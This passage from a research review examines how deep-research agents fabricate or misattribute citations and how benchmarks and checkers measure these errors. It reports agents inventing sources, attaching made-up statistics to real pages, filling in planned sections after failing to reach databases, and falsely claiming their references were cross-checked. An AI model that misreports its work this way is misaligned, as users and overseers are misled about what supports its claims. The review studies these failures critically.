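Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the method can also make the rates too high. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. Half of the questions were in Chinese, and archive coverage varies by language. The program also treated a site's "too many requests" response as a broken link. When Rao and colleagues later opened a sample of ambiguous links from another dataset in a real browser, 99% of the pages that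 had returned that response were working. About half of the addresses where the connection had failed were also working, or at least still in operation behind a barrier.

Other errors make the rates too low. An invented address isn't counted if its site blocks automated visitors. It also isn't counted if the site answers every request with code 200, as some sites did in Zhang's tests.

Four OpenAI search models had about 109 broken links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of the pages. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models made the addresses up, but the result is odd enough to treat with particular caution, as it could also be an artefact. For instance, if some software had added a tracking tag to the end of each address, the archive might have the page only under the untagged address, and every dead page would look invented.

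The study's second dataset is larger but provides little evidence about invention. It contains 168,021 links from three models answering expert questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% of those links were broken. Rao and colleagues collected the links from the records that the companies' search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. The models can hardly have invented addresses that their search tools gave them, so the broken links are mostly dead links in search results. Broken links were most common for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in medicine, at 17.4%, compared with 4.0% for the same model in mathematics.

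An invented link can look ordinary. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write literature reviews on the subjects of 100 published reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, wrote that cameras on buses can count passengers and cited a page on ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers. The address had a plausible number and title, "A vision-based system for in-vehicle crowd monitoring", but Li and colleagues found that it did not exist. ResearchGate often blocks automated checkers, so an automated check alone would have been unreliable for this link.

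### Live pages that do not support the statement

A working link proves only that the page exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, the benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, almost every paper the agents cited was real, but 15.9% of the real papers did not support the claims they were cited for. A language model judged this from each paper's title and abstract, so it may have rejected some claims that the body of the paper supports.

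Some citations are real but off-topic. *BizSage* (2026) compares a business research system with several others by looking up their references in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications. One of the others, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references in twenty literature surveys, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a check for existence alone, but about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields.

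Misreported sources are harder to catch when the report gets their subject right. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, OpenAI Deep Research credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a training method in which a model earns a reward of 1 if its database query returns the correct answer. The cited paper does describe that method, so a reader who followed the link might not notice that no Kulkarni is among its authors. A Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject, which the report didn't cite. Li and colleagues suspect that the model remembered that paper from training and merged the two.

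In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how far quality falls across three successive checks. They gave 14 models a search tool and research questions from two benchmarks. A rule-based parser, which uses no language model, then paired each sentence in the reports with its citations. A pair passed "Link Works" if the page returned readable content, and "Relevant Content" if an LLM judge found that the page covered the same topic as the sentence. It passed "Fact Check" if a judge found that the page supported the sentence's facts, figures and dates or was consistent with them. It failed if they were contradicted, missing or uncertain.

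| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links all worked, and over nine in ten of its citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half led to a page that supported the sentence citing it. Many readers spot-check a few links to see whether they open, but this would badly mislead them about how well the sources support such a report.

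The last column may be too harsh. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to every uncited sentence before it. That matches how many people write, but it also attributes introductory remarks and the agent's own conclusions to the cited page. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the fact-checking judge received the same shortened text, it would have failed every true statement whose support came later on the page.

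The sample may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues list 130 questions, but several of the models' completion rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, not out of 130.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models. GPT-5.4's share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which they report as 42%.

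They attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that a model given more pages is more likely to mix them up. This is plausible, but agents that search more probably also write longer reports, with more sentences for each citation to cover, and the parser's rule would then lower the score even if the agent mixed up nothing. The scores at two tool calls, 78.6% and 80.0%, may also rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5 would give those figures. Claude's steady decline from 74.4% at 10 calls to 57.9% at 150 is better evidence of a real but moderate effect.

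### Checking every statement against every source

Checking only the cited page misses a common fault, in which the report lists a good source but cites a different one. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, avoided this by comparing each statement with every source that the report lists. They recorded the results in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise. In the support grid, *S*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Two scores follow:

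citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ

Accuracy is the same as citation precision. Thoroughness resembles recall but differs from it because it counts pairs of statements and sources. In the worked example in *DeepTRACE*, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. An answer with one accurate citation for every statement would score only a third on thoroughness if three of its sources supported each statement.

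A third score, closer to recall, is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the statements cite those sources.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public systems 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

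| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements no listed source supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

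The abstract of *DeepTRACE*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives citation accuracy as 40 to 80%. The lower end is uncertain because Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

Nearly three-quarters of YouChat's citations were accurate, yet its sources didn't support three-quarters of its relevant statements, so precision alone isn't enough. Perplexity's figures are harder to accept. If 58% of its citations were accurate, many of its statements must have had support, but the last column shows almost none that did. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had labelled irrelevant to the question, or if the citations came from a small share of the answers. The ranking of GPT-5's research agent above the others is probably more reliable than any single percentage here.

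### DeepResearch Bench's citation test

The earlier standard, which many later tests adapt, is FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench. It is unrelated to Google's FACTS benchmark. DeepResearch Bench has 100 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, which Du and colleagues based on the subjects of about 44,000 real research requests.

The test starts with a language model that extracts each statement from a report together with the address it cites. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, only one stays in. A tool then fetches the page's text, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets out the formula for the resulting score. For a set of *T* tasks, where report *t* has *u*ₜ different pairs of statement and address, and the pages support *s*ₜ of them,

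citation accuracy = (1/*T*) × Σ (*s*ₜ / *u*ₜ)

This score averages the percentages for each report, so a report with few citations counts as much as one with many. If one report has two citations, both supported, and another has 100, of which 50 are supported, the score is 75%, although only 52 of the 102 citations are supported. A second score, effective citations, is the average number of supported pairs per report.

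| Research agent | Citation accuracy, 2025 | Effective citations, 2025 | Citation accuracy, later version | Effective citations, later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | 82.6% | 31.2 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 111.2 | 78.3% | 165.3 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | 75.0% | 39.8 |
| Doubao | | | 52.9% | 52.6 |
| LangChain's open agent with GPT-5 | | | 32.9% | 21.1 |

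The later figures come from a third party's notes on *DeepResearch Bench*, after its acceptance at ICLR 2026. In those notes, LangChain's agent had the best score of any system for report quality and the worst for citation accuracy, which illustrates that citation scores don't measure the quality of the whole report.

Doubao's score is a useful check on Rao and colleagues' archive method. That method classed all of Doubao's links as invented, and they excluded Doubao because the pattern looked anomalous. But a judge can only find support on a page that exists, so if about half of Doubao's citations passed this test, the archive method must have badly misclassified its links.

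These scores cannot be compared with new ones. In May 2026 DeepResearch Bench replaced its citation judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini, because Google was withdrawing a related model that graded report quality. The project planned to rescore the original agents and keep old and new results on separate leaderboards. Its announcement compares the new judge of report quality with human raters, but does not do so for the new citation judge.

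*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises two more objections to the test. Redundant or low-quality sources can raise the number of effective citations without making a report more informative. The test also judges each citation separately, so it fails both citations when two pages support a statement only together, as the history pages do for statement 7. The paper introduces a research agent that had scored below a simpler version on citation accuracy. When the researchers let several citations count together, the two versions were almost level, at 90.5% and 90.4%. The researchers had an interest in that result because they were testing their own agent, but the flaw is real. DeepResearch Bench's successor, released in February 2026, dropped the citation test and instead measures whether a report contains the facts that an expert's article would.

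### Statements without a citation

Statements 8, 9 and 10 in the Mill Lane report have no links, so a test that starts from links never examines them, even though an agent can invent content there as easily as anywhere else. *ReportBench* is unusual in checking uncited statements separately. After removing common knowledge, Li and colleagues found an average of 88 cited and 39 uncited factual statements in each report by OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini Deep Research averaged 96 cited and 50 uncited. About a third of the factual statements therefore had no link.

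The cited page supported 78.9% of OpenAI's cited statements and 72.9% of Gemini's. Counting the uncited statements as well turns these into rough figures for recall:

OpenAI: (0.789 × 88.2) / (88.2 + 38.9) ≈ 55%

Gemini: (0.729 × 96.2) / (96.2 + 49.6) ≈ 48%

These results are close to those of a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, which, according to Rao and colleagues, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The methods differ too much to conclude that nothing improved, but a reader of a 2025 research report could still trace only about half of its statements to a source that supported them.

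Two Gemini models with web access each judged every uncited statement three times, and the majority verdict accepted 95.8% of OpenAI's statements and 92.2% of Gemini's. Most uncited statements were therefore probably true, and it would be wrong to treat a missing citation as a sign of invention. The six verdicts are not fully independent, because the two models are closely related and likely to share mistakes. They also measure whether a statement is true, not whether the agent got it from a source, so a lucky guess about the bridge's weight limit would pass.

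### How the checks go wrong

In 2025, Gemini's research agent had a citation accuracy of 81% in DeepResearch Bench, 73% in *ReportBench*, and 50% or 40% in *DeepTRACE*. The questions differed and the product may have changed between tests, but the rules of each check also matter a great deal. Take the eight citations in the Mill Lane report:

| Rule | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| Read archived copies and let citations support a statement together | 6/8 = 75% |
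| Read only live pages, and fail any that won't open | 5/8 = 63% |
| Read archived copies, but require each page to support the whole statement alone | 4/8 = 50% |
| Read only live pages, and leave out any that won't open | 5/6 = 83% |

The last rule gives the highest score because it removes the invented traffic survey from the count. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used such a rule, excluding the roughly 15% of pages their tool couldn't read from every score that depended on page text. They reasoned that a user couldn't have read those pages either, which is fair for a paywalled page but too lenient for an invented address. *ReportBench*, by contrast, counted the invented ResearchGate link as a mismatch.

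Automated link checks are weakest on journal articles, which are often a report's best sources, because many academic publishers block them. In Rao and colleagues' larger dataset, 7 to 17% of links, depending on the model, returned code 403, and most of these led to academic publishers. Reddit also limits automated requests. Reddit links made up 18% of GPT-5.1's total, and Rao and colleagues counted them as working after testing some by hand. Counting them as broken would have raised the model's share of broken links from 8.5% to 26.7%.

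Pages also change after the agent reads them. If the council postpones the reopening to 26 March and updates its notice, a checker who opens the link a week later will find statement 2 wrong, even though the agent reported the original notice correctly. An archived copy from the day the agent read the page would show what the notice said then, but small council pages seldom have one. The same problem is more common with news pages and price lists.

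Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked people to repeat 100 of the roughly 80,000 support judgements made by a language-model judge, and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two. If the people and the model had each found support in half of the cases, they would have agreed on 81% of them. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 verdicts while adjusting their judge, but did not publish a rate of agreement.

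Such errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge gets 19% of its verdicts wrong, whichever way the right answer goes. For an agent whose citations are 80% accurate, the measured score would be

(0.80 × 0.81) + (0.20 × 0.19) ≈ 69%

For an agent at 40%, it would be about 44%. The judge makes the good agent look worse and the bad one look better, so the true gap between two agents may be wider than the published gap.

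A judge can disagree with human labels without being wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) introduces a checking agent that scores close to perfect on several older test sets, and attributes most of the remaining differences to people labelling similar cases inconsistently. It publishes the reasoning behind each of its labels so that others can challenge them. Support is often a matter of degree. If a page says the repairs will cost "under £90,000", reasonable people could disagree about whether it supports a figure of £86,000.

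The newest checking rules allow for this. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, the judge can find a citation supported, partly supported or contradicted, or decide that there isn't enough material to tell. A page that the checker failed to open doesn't count as a contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the statement is true. It may use other sources for that, but they can't make a bad citation count as supported. Under these rules, statement 4 would fail the citation check but could still be judged true.

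A cited page may support a statement and still be unreliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Accurate citations to pages the agent never opened

An agent could cite the council's notice correctly for the 8 March closure without having fetched it. It could have got the date in at least three other ways:

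- The search results showed the notice's address with an excerpt that included the date.
- A newspaper article gave the date and linked to the notice, and the agent copied the link.
- The model remembered the fact from training, then searched for a page that matched it.

For an old closure, the model might even have remembered the address. All of these citations would pass every check, because the checks compare the report with the page without any record of what the agent did.

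The third route may be common. Khan and Bhuyan's Joker example was a small-scale version of it. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, Wallat and colleagues found that models had added as many as 57% of citations afterwards in the systems they studied.

About 65% of the broken links from OpenAI Deep Research led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign of real retrieval, and suggest that the agent found the pages in a slightly outdated search index. But a model that reproduced addresses from memory would show the same pattern, because training data also contains many old addresses.

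This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the bridge closes on 8 March, since the notice confirms the date. It matters more if the excerpt left out something important, or if the user is paying for research and believes the agent read 113 pages. To find out what the agent relied on, an evaluator needs to see its intermediate work, such as its plans and research notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare these with the finished report.

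## At which step of a research run do errors arise?

Researchers need an agent's intermediate work to tell whether a false statement in its final report began as a bad summary of one page, a careless note or a slip in the write-up. Studies that trace errors this way suggest that agents stay fairly close to the source when they condense a single page, and make errors far more often when they combine several. The studies differ on whether most errors start early or late in a run, largely because they use different rules to decide where an error started.

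### Searcher, researcher and orchestrator

Many research agents are teams of agents with separate jobs. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues studied the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three have the same basic roles:

- A searcher condenses the pages that a search returns into summaries or short extracts.
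- A researcher works from the searcher's output and writes notes with citations.
- An orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report.

AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time. AI-Q gets its search summaries from Tavily, an outside search service that returns a short answer based on the top three results for each query.

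At most hand-overs, a shorter text replaces a longer one. The next agent usually sees only the shorter text, so it can't restore a lost qualification such as "to motor vehicles" in the Eastmere notice. Citations are easy to lose because a fact makes sense without one. A researcher may merge two sentences from different sources and keep only one link. MS-Agent's agents cite each other's notes by internal codes. The orchestrator is supposed to replace these codes with web addresses, but it sometimes leaves them in the report, where they mean nothing to a reader.

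Repeated editing can damage a text too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% per round, so a couple of revisions would do little harm to a typical report. However, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator replaces its whole draft every time it revises.

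### How an error changes on the way

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a chain of four agents to see what happened to them. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer wrote them up, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the first step.

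In one illustration, Boeing's cost of sales appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a cost increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer, who has no filings to check, approves it. By then a reader would have to undo a calculation to find the original mistake. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final text. The detection rate fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations.

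GPT-4o may have missed some errors simply because they were no longer there, which would explain part of that fall. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 39% of the altered figures did not appear in the final report. The same may have happened in the first experiment.

Adding agents doesn't always increase errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models answer general-knowledge questions in chains. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer, and could correct mistakes from its own knowledge. An orchestrator that has only a researcher's notes on an obscure council notice is more like Singh and Pawar's reviewer.

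### Testing each agent against its own input

To find out which agent made a mistake, Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with the text that its author received, and assume that this text is correct. A researcher that accurately repeats a searcher's invention therefore passes. The judge, GPT-5 mini, works through up to three questions:

1. Does the agent's input fully support the sentence? If not, the sentence is a hallucination.
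2. Do the parts of the input that carry citations support it on their own? If not, the agent has relied on uncited input.
3. Does the sentence repeat the citations it needs? If it has none, it is an uncited output. If it has some but not enough, it has insufficient citations.

| Error | What the agent received | What it wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | "Repairs will cost £86,000", citing the notice | "Repairs will cost £68,000", citing the notice |
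| Reliance on uncited input | "Repairs will cost £86,000", with no citation | The same sentence, citing the notice |
| Uncited output | "Repairs will cost £86,000", citing the notice | The same sentence, with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The closure date, citing the notice, and the date of the last closure, citing a newspaper | "The bridge will close on 8 March, for the first time since 2019", citing only the notice |

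A hallucination is the only error that means this particular agent added something, and what it added can still be true. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator gave details of a Japanese study on food safety that were missing from its notes, although the cited page discussed some of them. The study was probably in the model's training data.

### Tracing one sentence

One of AI-Q's reports stated that the US Space Force had plans to put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The trace went as follows:

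1. The judge compared the sentence with the pages it cited. They were real articles, but they didn't mention the plan, so the sentence failed and the trace began.
2. The orchestrator had worked from a researcher's notes. The notes described the plan and cited the same articles, so the orchestrator passed.
3. The researcher had worked from search results. Tavily's answer described the plan, and the researcher had attached the addresses that came with it, so the researcher passed too.
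4. Tavily's answer was supposed to summarise the retrieved pages. None of them contained the plan, so the trace ended there with a hallucination by the searcher.

If the orchestrator had copied the claim but dropped the links, the trace would have stopped at step 2 with an uncited output, and the invention further back would have gone unnoticed. The method finds the last agent to make a mistake, which may not be the agent that invented the content.

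An orchestrator can also make invented content harder to spot by summarising it. In another AI-Q run, a researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on a Google cloud service. The orchestrator reduced them to a vague statement that such scheduling was possible and kept the link to Google's real documentation.

### One page or several

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sampled items with any of the four errors. For extracts, the only possible error was missing context that changed the meaning or made the extract impossible to interpret.

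| Agent's job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Searcher: summary of one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | | 61.6% | |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time had by far the lowest error rate. The 0.9% is one error in 110 sentences, and it may make MS-Agent look slightly better than it is, because its searcher copies pages shorter than 2,000 characters instead of summarising them. The 62.0% for several pages comes from Tavily's answers, and Tavily's model may differ from the others in other ways besides the number of pages it reads.

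Most of the researcher agents' mistakes were hallucinations. In AI-Q, hallucinations accounted for 79% of the researcher's mistakes and appeared in about 56% of its sampled sentences. They accounted for 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes and appeared in about 10% of its sampled sentences.

The orchestrators in AI-Q and MS-Agent also run on much stronger models than the other roles. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and the small Nemotron Nano 30B as researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as orchestrator, GPT-5 mini as researcher and reporter, and GPT-5 nano as searcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and most of its mistakes at every stage are hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that a model's strength largely determines which kind of error it makes. They caution that they did not test this by giving every role the same model.

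Errors evidently depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the strength of the model. Within MS-Agent, the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, made the fewest mistakes. It summarised one page at a time with almost no errors, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made errors in about half of its sentences when it had to combine material.

### Which errors reached the final report

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
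| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors traced to other agents | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | Reporter 47.4% | None |
| Hallucinations, as a share of all errors | About 31% | About 11% | 95% |

Multiplying the share of sentences that failed by the share of errors that were hallucinations gives a rough rate of invention per sentence: 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports had worse citations than AI-Q's but probably contained less invention. Its leftover note codes lowered its recall without adding false content. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to real sources that did not contain them.

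AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for 84.7% of the errors in its reports even though its researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. Some of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. But the tracing rule also inflates the orchestrator's share. The percentages correspond to about 236 errors, 200 of them at the orchestrator, and about 140 of those 200 were citation mistakes. The trace stopped at each of these without checking whether the researcher had invented the content. Since more than half of the researcher's sampled sentences contained an invention, some of the 140 probably conceal one. The 31% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. (Fixing the citation mistakes is still worthwhile, and two small changes to AI-Q raised its citation recall by about five points.)

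The automated labels agree reasonably well with human ones. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, they matched the final human labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people working separately reached a kappa of 0.71. Longer traces are less certain because they need several correct verdicts in a row. In more general tests of failed multi-agent runs, automatic methods do worse at finding the exact step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that in one setting these methods identified the right agent in 52 to 69% of cases but the right step in only 23 to 38%.

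### Six research agents, from plan to report

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the runs of commercial research agents from the plans, visited pages and interim summaries displayed on the companies' websites. They split each run into single claims and planned steps and checked these for four types of failure. The current version of the paper calls this scheme PING, for propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding.

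| Type | What it measures | Range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding: fabrication | Claims that nothing retrieved in the run supports | 9.8–15.1% of claims |
| Grounding: misattribution | Claims supported by a retrieved page, but not by the one cited | 7.5–21.4% of claims |
| Noise-induced | Relevant evidence that the agent found but did not use | 0.10–0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Intent: deviation | Planned steps that misread the request | 0.4–3.9% of steps |
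| Intent: neglect | Parts of the request that no step addressed | 4.2–28.5% of parts |
| Propagation | Planned steps that build on an earlier hallucination | 0.2–1.8% of steps |

The agents were from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. Grok's site did not show the agent's plans, so Grok is included only in the first three rows.

Fabrication is the only row that closely matches invented content as defined here. The noise score measures omission. It sorts retrieved passages into groups by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. Each group that the agent ignored adds a penalty of

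*S* × *N* / *R*

where *S* is the number of passages in the group, *R* is its rank (1 is the most relevant), and *N* is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total.

The agents differed more in the kind of grounding error than in the total. OpenAI's agent fabricated 14.6% of its claims and misattributed 7.5%, while Perplexity's fabricated 9.8% and misattributed 12.2%. The total was about 22% for OpenAI, Perplexity and Gemini, 23% for Qwen, 28% for Grok and 32% for Salesforce. Two-thirds of Salesforce's grounding errors were misattributions.

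These rates are not typical of everyday use. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions and kept the 75 that provoked the most hallucination. They added 25 questions altered to have no correct answer. On these unanswerable questions, Gemini's agent never recognised the problem in either of two attempts, and OpenAI's recognised it in 28% of cases. Salesforce's agent recognised it in 80%, but it got none of the 25 answerable questions right, so it was mostly declining to answer.

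The verifier scored 95.2% on a standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on a scientific one. Two people checked its output on 20 runs, and Zhan and colleagues used their corrections to improve its prompts over three rounds. The share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%. Because the corrections came from the same 20 runs, the 4% probably understates the error rate on new ones.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

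Zhan and colleagues conclude that early hallucinations cause later ones. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of a run. Yet the propagation rate in the table is below 2% for every agent.

The rate in the table counts only planned steps that rest on a false claim, whereas the domino analysis also links two unsupported claims whenever the earlier one implies the later one. If an agent invents a repair cost in its notes and repeats it in the report, that counts as a link, although the agent has only copied its own mistake. Errors that lead to others must also come before them, so they would tend to fall earlier in the run in any case. The analysis is good evidence that agents seldom remove an early invented claim, but weaker evidence that one invented claim causes different ones.

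For questions with short answers, Zhan and colleagues also had a model look for the earliest error that caused each failed run to fail. For most agents, the most common such error was a fabrication in an interim summary.

Zhan and colleagues report two patterns in how agents use retrieved pages. Agents draw mostly on pages retrieved early, even when later ones are more relevant. They also ignore small groups of passages more often than large ones of similar relevance (83.6% against 74.4%), which Zhan and colleagues interpret as a preference for repeated information. The second finding is less secure because a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, which makes larger groups more likely to count. If the preference is real, an agent could easily overlook a corrected reopening date on a council's site when five news pages repeat the old one.

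### Fourteen kinds of failure

The AI agent team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, gives a broader classification in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* They built a benchmark called FINDER by having experts rewrite the 100 DeepResearch Bench questions as longer, more demanding tasks, with 419 checklist items for grading. From about 1,000 reports, they then developed DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Reasoning accounted for 28% of failures, retrieval for 33%, and generation, meaning the writing of the report, for 39%.

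Invented content was the most common of the 14 kinds of failure, at 18.95% of the total, followed by relying on memory instead of gathering enough outside information, at 16.3%. DEFT's term for invented content is "strategic content fabrication", but the study doesn't show that the agents had a strategy. In the team's example, Kimi K2 claimed that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year over two decades, although such results are generally not public.

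The 18.95% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of reports or statements were invented. Some scores allow a rough count of failures per system. For *E* failures of one group in 100 tasks, the score is

100 × cos((*E* / 100) × (π / 2))

Gemini's research agent had 29 failures in the writing group, OpenAI's o3 agent had 71 and Kimi K2 had 87. These counts include poor structure and wrong formats as well as invented content.

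The share of invention could be higher than 18.95%, because the team filed some cases under other labels. In a case filed under rigid planning, Perplexity's agent planned a statistical review of corrosion research, found that it couldn't reach the databases, and filled in every planned section anyway. In another, filed under failed verification, a report cited pages that did not exist and included a claim that all its references had been cross-checked.

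The tasks may have encouraged agents to invent content. One asked for interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another for user interviews and performance benchmarks. An agent that can only search and read can't conduct an interview, so it has to leave a gap in the report or make something up. The forced choices in Zhu and colleagues' experiments put models in a similar position.

There is also a problem with how the team identified invention. Five language models did the first round of sorting, working from failure reports they had written on each run. The one published report, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrongly lists "Obsidian Bases", a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention. Obsidian (2025) announced the feature as a new core plugin in May of that year. Gemini had apparently relied on out-of-date memory, which is the kind of error it was meant to detect.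 Human experts refined the categories afterwards, and their later labels agreed well with a model's on the three broad groups (alpha values of 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect). This agreement supports the broad groups more strongly than it supports any particular finding of invention.

### Why the three studies give different answers

| | Hirsch and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | OPPO's team |
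| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they count | Sentences that need a citation | Claims and planned steps | Failures in reports |
| What counts as invention | Content missing from the agent's own input | Claims that nothing retrieved in the run supports | Plausible content that a judge considers unfounded |
| How much they find | About 31% of AI-Q's errors | 9.8–15.1% of claims | 18.95% of failures |
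| Where they place an error | At the last agent to make a mistake | At the earliest linked error | In the group that fits the type of failure |

The 31% and the 18.95% have different denominators, so we can't conclude from them that AI-Q invents more than the agents OPPO tested. AI-Q's figure of roughly 13% of sentences is more comparable to Zhan's 9.8 to 15.1% of claims. Their similarity may be a coincidence, since Zhan chose questions that provoke hallucination and Hirsch did not.

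Much of the apparent conflict over timing arises because the studies use different rules to assign an error to a step. Suppose a researcher invents the £86,000 repair cost and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation. Hirsch's method assigns the error to the orchestrator, Zhan's analysis can trace it back to the researcher's note, and OPPO's team would probably classify it as a generation error. All three results are compatible with most invention beginning when an agent turns several sources into new text, whether in interim notes or in the report.

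The studies also seem to disagree about how much the model matters. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent for 20 questions and found almost the same timing of errors and the same preference for early pages. They attribute these patterns to the way the agent works. But they didn't report how many errors each model made. GPT-5 could have made far fewer errors at the same points in the run, which would fit Hirsch's suspicion that stronger models invent less.

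The type of task also affects where errors arise, though these figures cover wrong answers in general rather than invented content alone. According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers, went wrong while the agent was choosing where to search. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent put its findings together. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), whose tasks require long chains of calculation from many sources, attributes 12 to 14% of errors to retrieval and over 70% to working out the answer or misjudging how certain it was.

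## Does training teach models to claim research they did not do?

When an agent can't open a page, some methods of training and testing favour making something up over admitting the failure. An argument about how tests award points supports this claim, as do OpenAI's records of false claims by its own models.

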